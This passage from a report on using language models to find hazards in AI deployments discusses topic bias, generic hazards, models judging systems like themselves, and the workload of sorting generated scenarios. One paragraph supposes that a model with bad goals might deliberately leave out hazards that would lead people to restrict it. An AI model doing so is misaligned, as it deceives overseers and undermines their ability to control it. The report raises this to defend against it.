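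Fröhling and colleagues also measured the bias towards certain subjects. Between 42% and 78% of the simulated participants' risks were social, and none concerned the environment, although one risk the specialists added was electronic waste from discarded toys. Social consequences also dominated when they tried Meta's Llama 3.3 and OpenAI's GPT-5, so a better model may not fix this. A taxonomy might, because a program can prompt the model about each of the six biosphere aspects in turn, and the output then has to cover soil and species. Fröhling and colleagues likewise suggest prompting for particular kinds of risk, though they haven't tested it.

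The evidence on generic hazards comes mainly from the seven specialists, who gave reasons for rejecting risks but didn't count how many were generic. Better instructions should make the hazards more specific. Govers and colleagues told their brainstorming assistant to explain how a harm would happen, and gave "Creates bias in the system" as an example of what not to write. A good answer was that the system rates CVs lower when the applicant's name isn't English.

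It is much less clear whether models merely repeat published lists. Gemini gave GPT-4o mini's scenarios low scores for originality, which suggests that they were familiar but doesn't prove that they were copied. A proper test would compare the generated hazards with databases that existed before the model's training ended, and then with incidents that happened afterwards. Researchers sometimes build in the repetition themselves. Govers and colleagues, for example, had their assistant assign each risk to one of six published categories, which did little to prompt risks outside those categories.

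Most of these results come from small models that are one or two years old. Today's best models are far more capable, so their scenarios should be more specific and better informed. It is harder to know whether a more capable model would have done better with the child and the toy, since GPT-4.1 mini surely had enough knowledge to think of that risk.

### When a model assesses systems like itself

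Suppose the electricity supplier's agent misreads a new rule about debt. If the supplier uses the same model to look for hazards, that model may misread the rule in the same way and miss the hazard. Models also tend to rate their own writing too favourably, which is why La Malfa and colleagues chose a judge from a different company. This is sensible, but companies train their models on much of the same text, so models from different companies are not fully independent.

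Tetteh and colleagues had their tool analyse its own design. They had already worked out eight rules for running such a tool safely, including logging every request to the model and guarding against system descriptions altered to steer the analysis. A pair of stronger models identified the concerns behind all eight rules, and a weaker pair identified those behind three. The tool's instructions included the rules, which could have prompted these answers, but in a separate comparison the tool identified the most concerns of this kind when it had no rules.

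This is good evidence that a strong model can find ordinary design flaws in an AI tool. More worryingly, a model with bad goals could deliberately leave out the hazards that would lead people to restrict it. None of these studies tested for that. Until somebody does, people should scan aspects such as situational awareness and persistence of intent themselves, even if they leave most of the others to a model.

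### Dividing the work

The experiments support Wisakanto and colleagues' advice that a person should sort a model's ideas. Fröhling and colleagues reach much the same conclusion, that models should provide a wide range of ideas for people to judge.

But sorting could easily become the slowest part. If a model writes four scenarios for each of the 1,830 pairs of aspects and a person spends 30 seconds on each scenario, reading them all takes 61 hours. At the same rate, the sets of three take 1,200 hours, or 30 working weeks. A second model could merge duplicates, which would help a lot. It would be less useful for removing weak scenarios, because a judge that gives an average plausibility score of 4.81 out of 5 rejects almost nothing.

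Voting is also a poor way to shorten the list. *ECHO* (2025) describes a method that collects judgements from crowd workers and a model, and keeps the harms that at least half of them choose. This threshold is reasonable for deciding which known harms fit a story, but in a search for new hazards it would throw out the electrician's accident if only one person had thought of it.

As with published examples, people should write down their own ideas before they read the model's. At the supplier, four assessors could each spend an hour on this while the model goes through the 61 aspects one at a time. The model would need a detailed description of the system, including facts that only the staff know, such as the Friday checks and the agent's permission to edit the medical register. The team could then delete anything that applies to every AI product, and show what remains to an electrician, a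 debt adviser and someone who depends on a ventilator at home. Their time is scarce, so asking them what is missing makes more sense than having them read thousands of scenarios.
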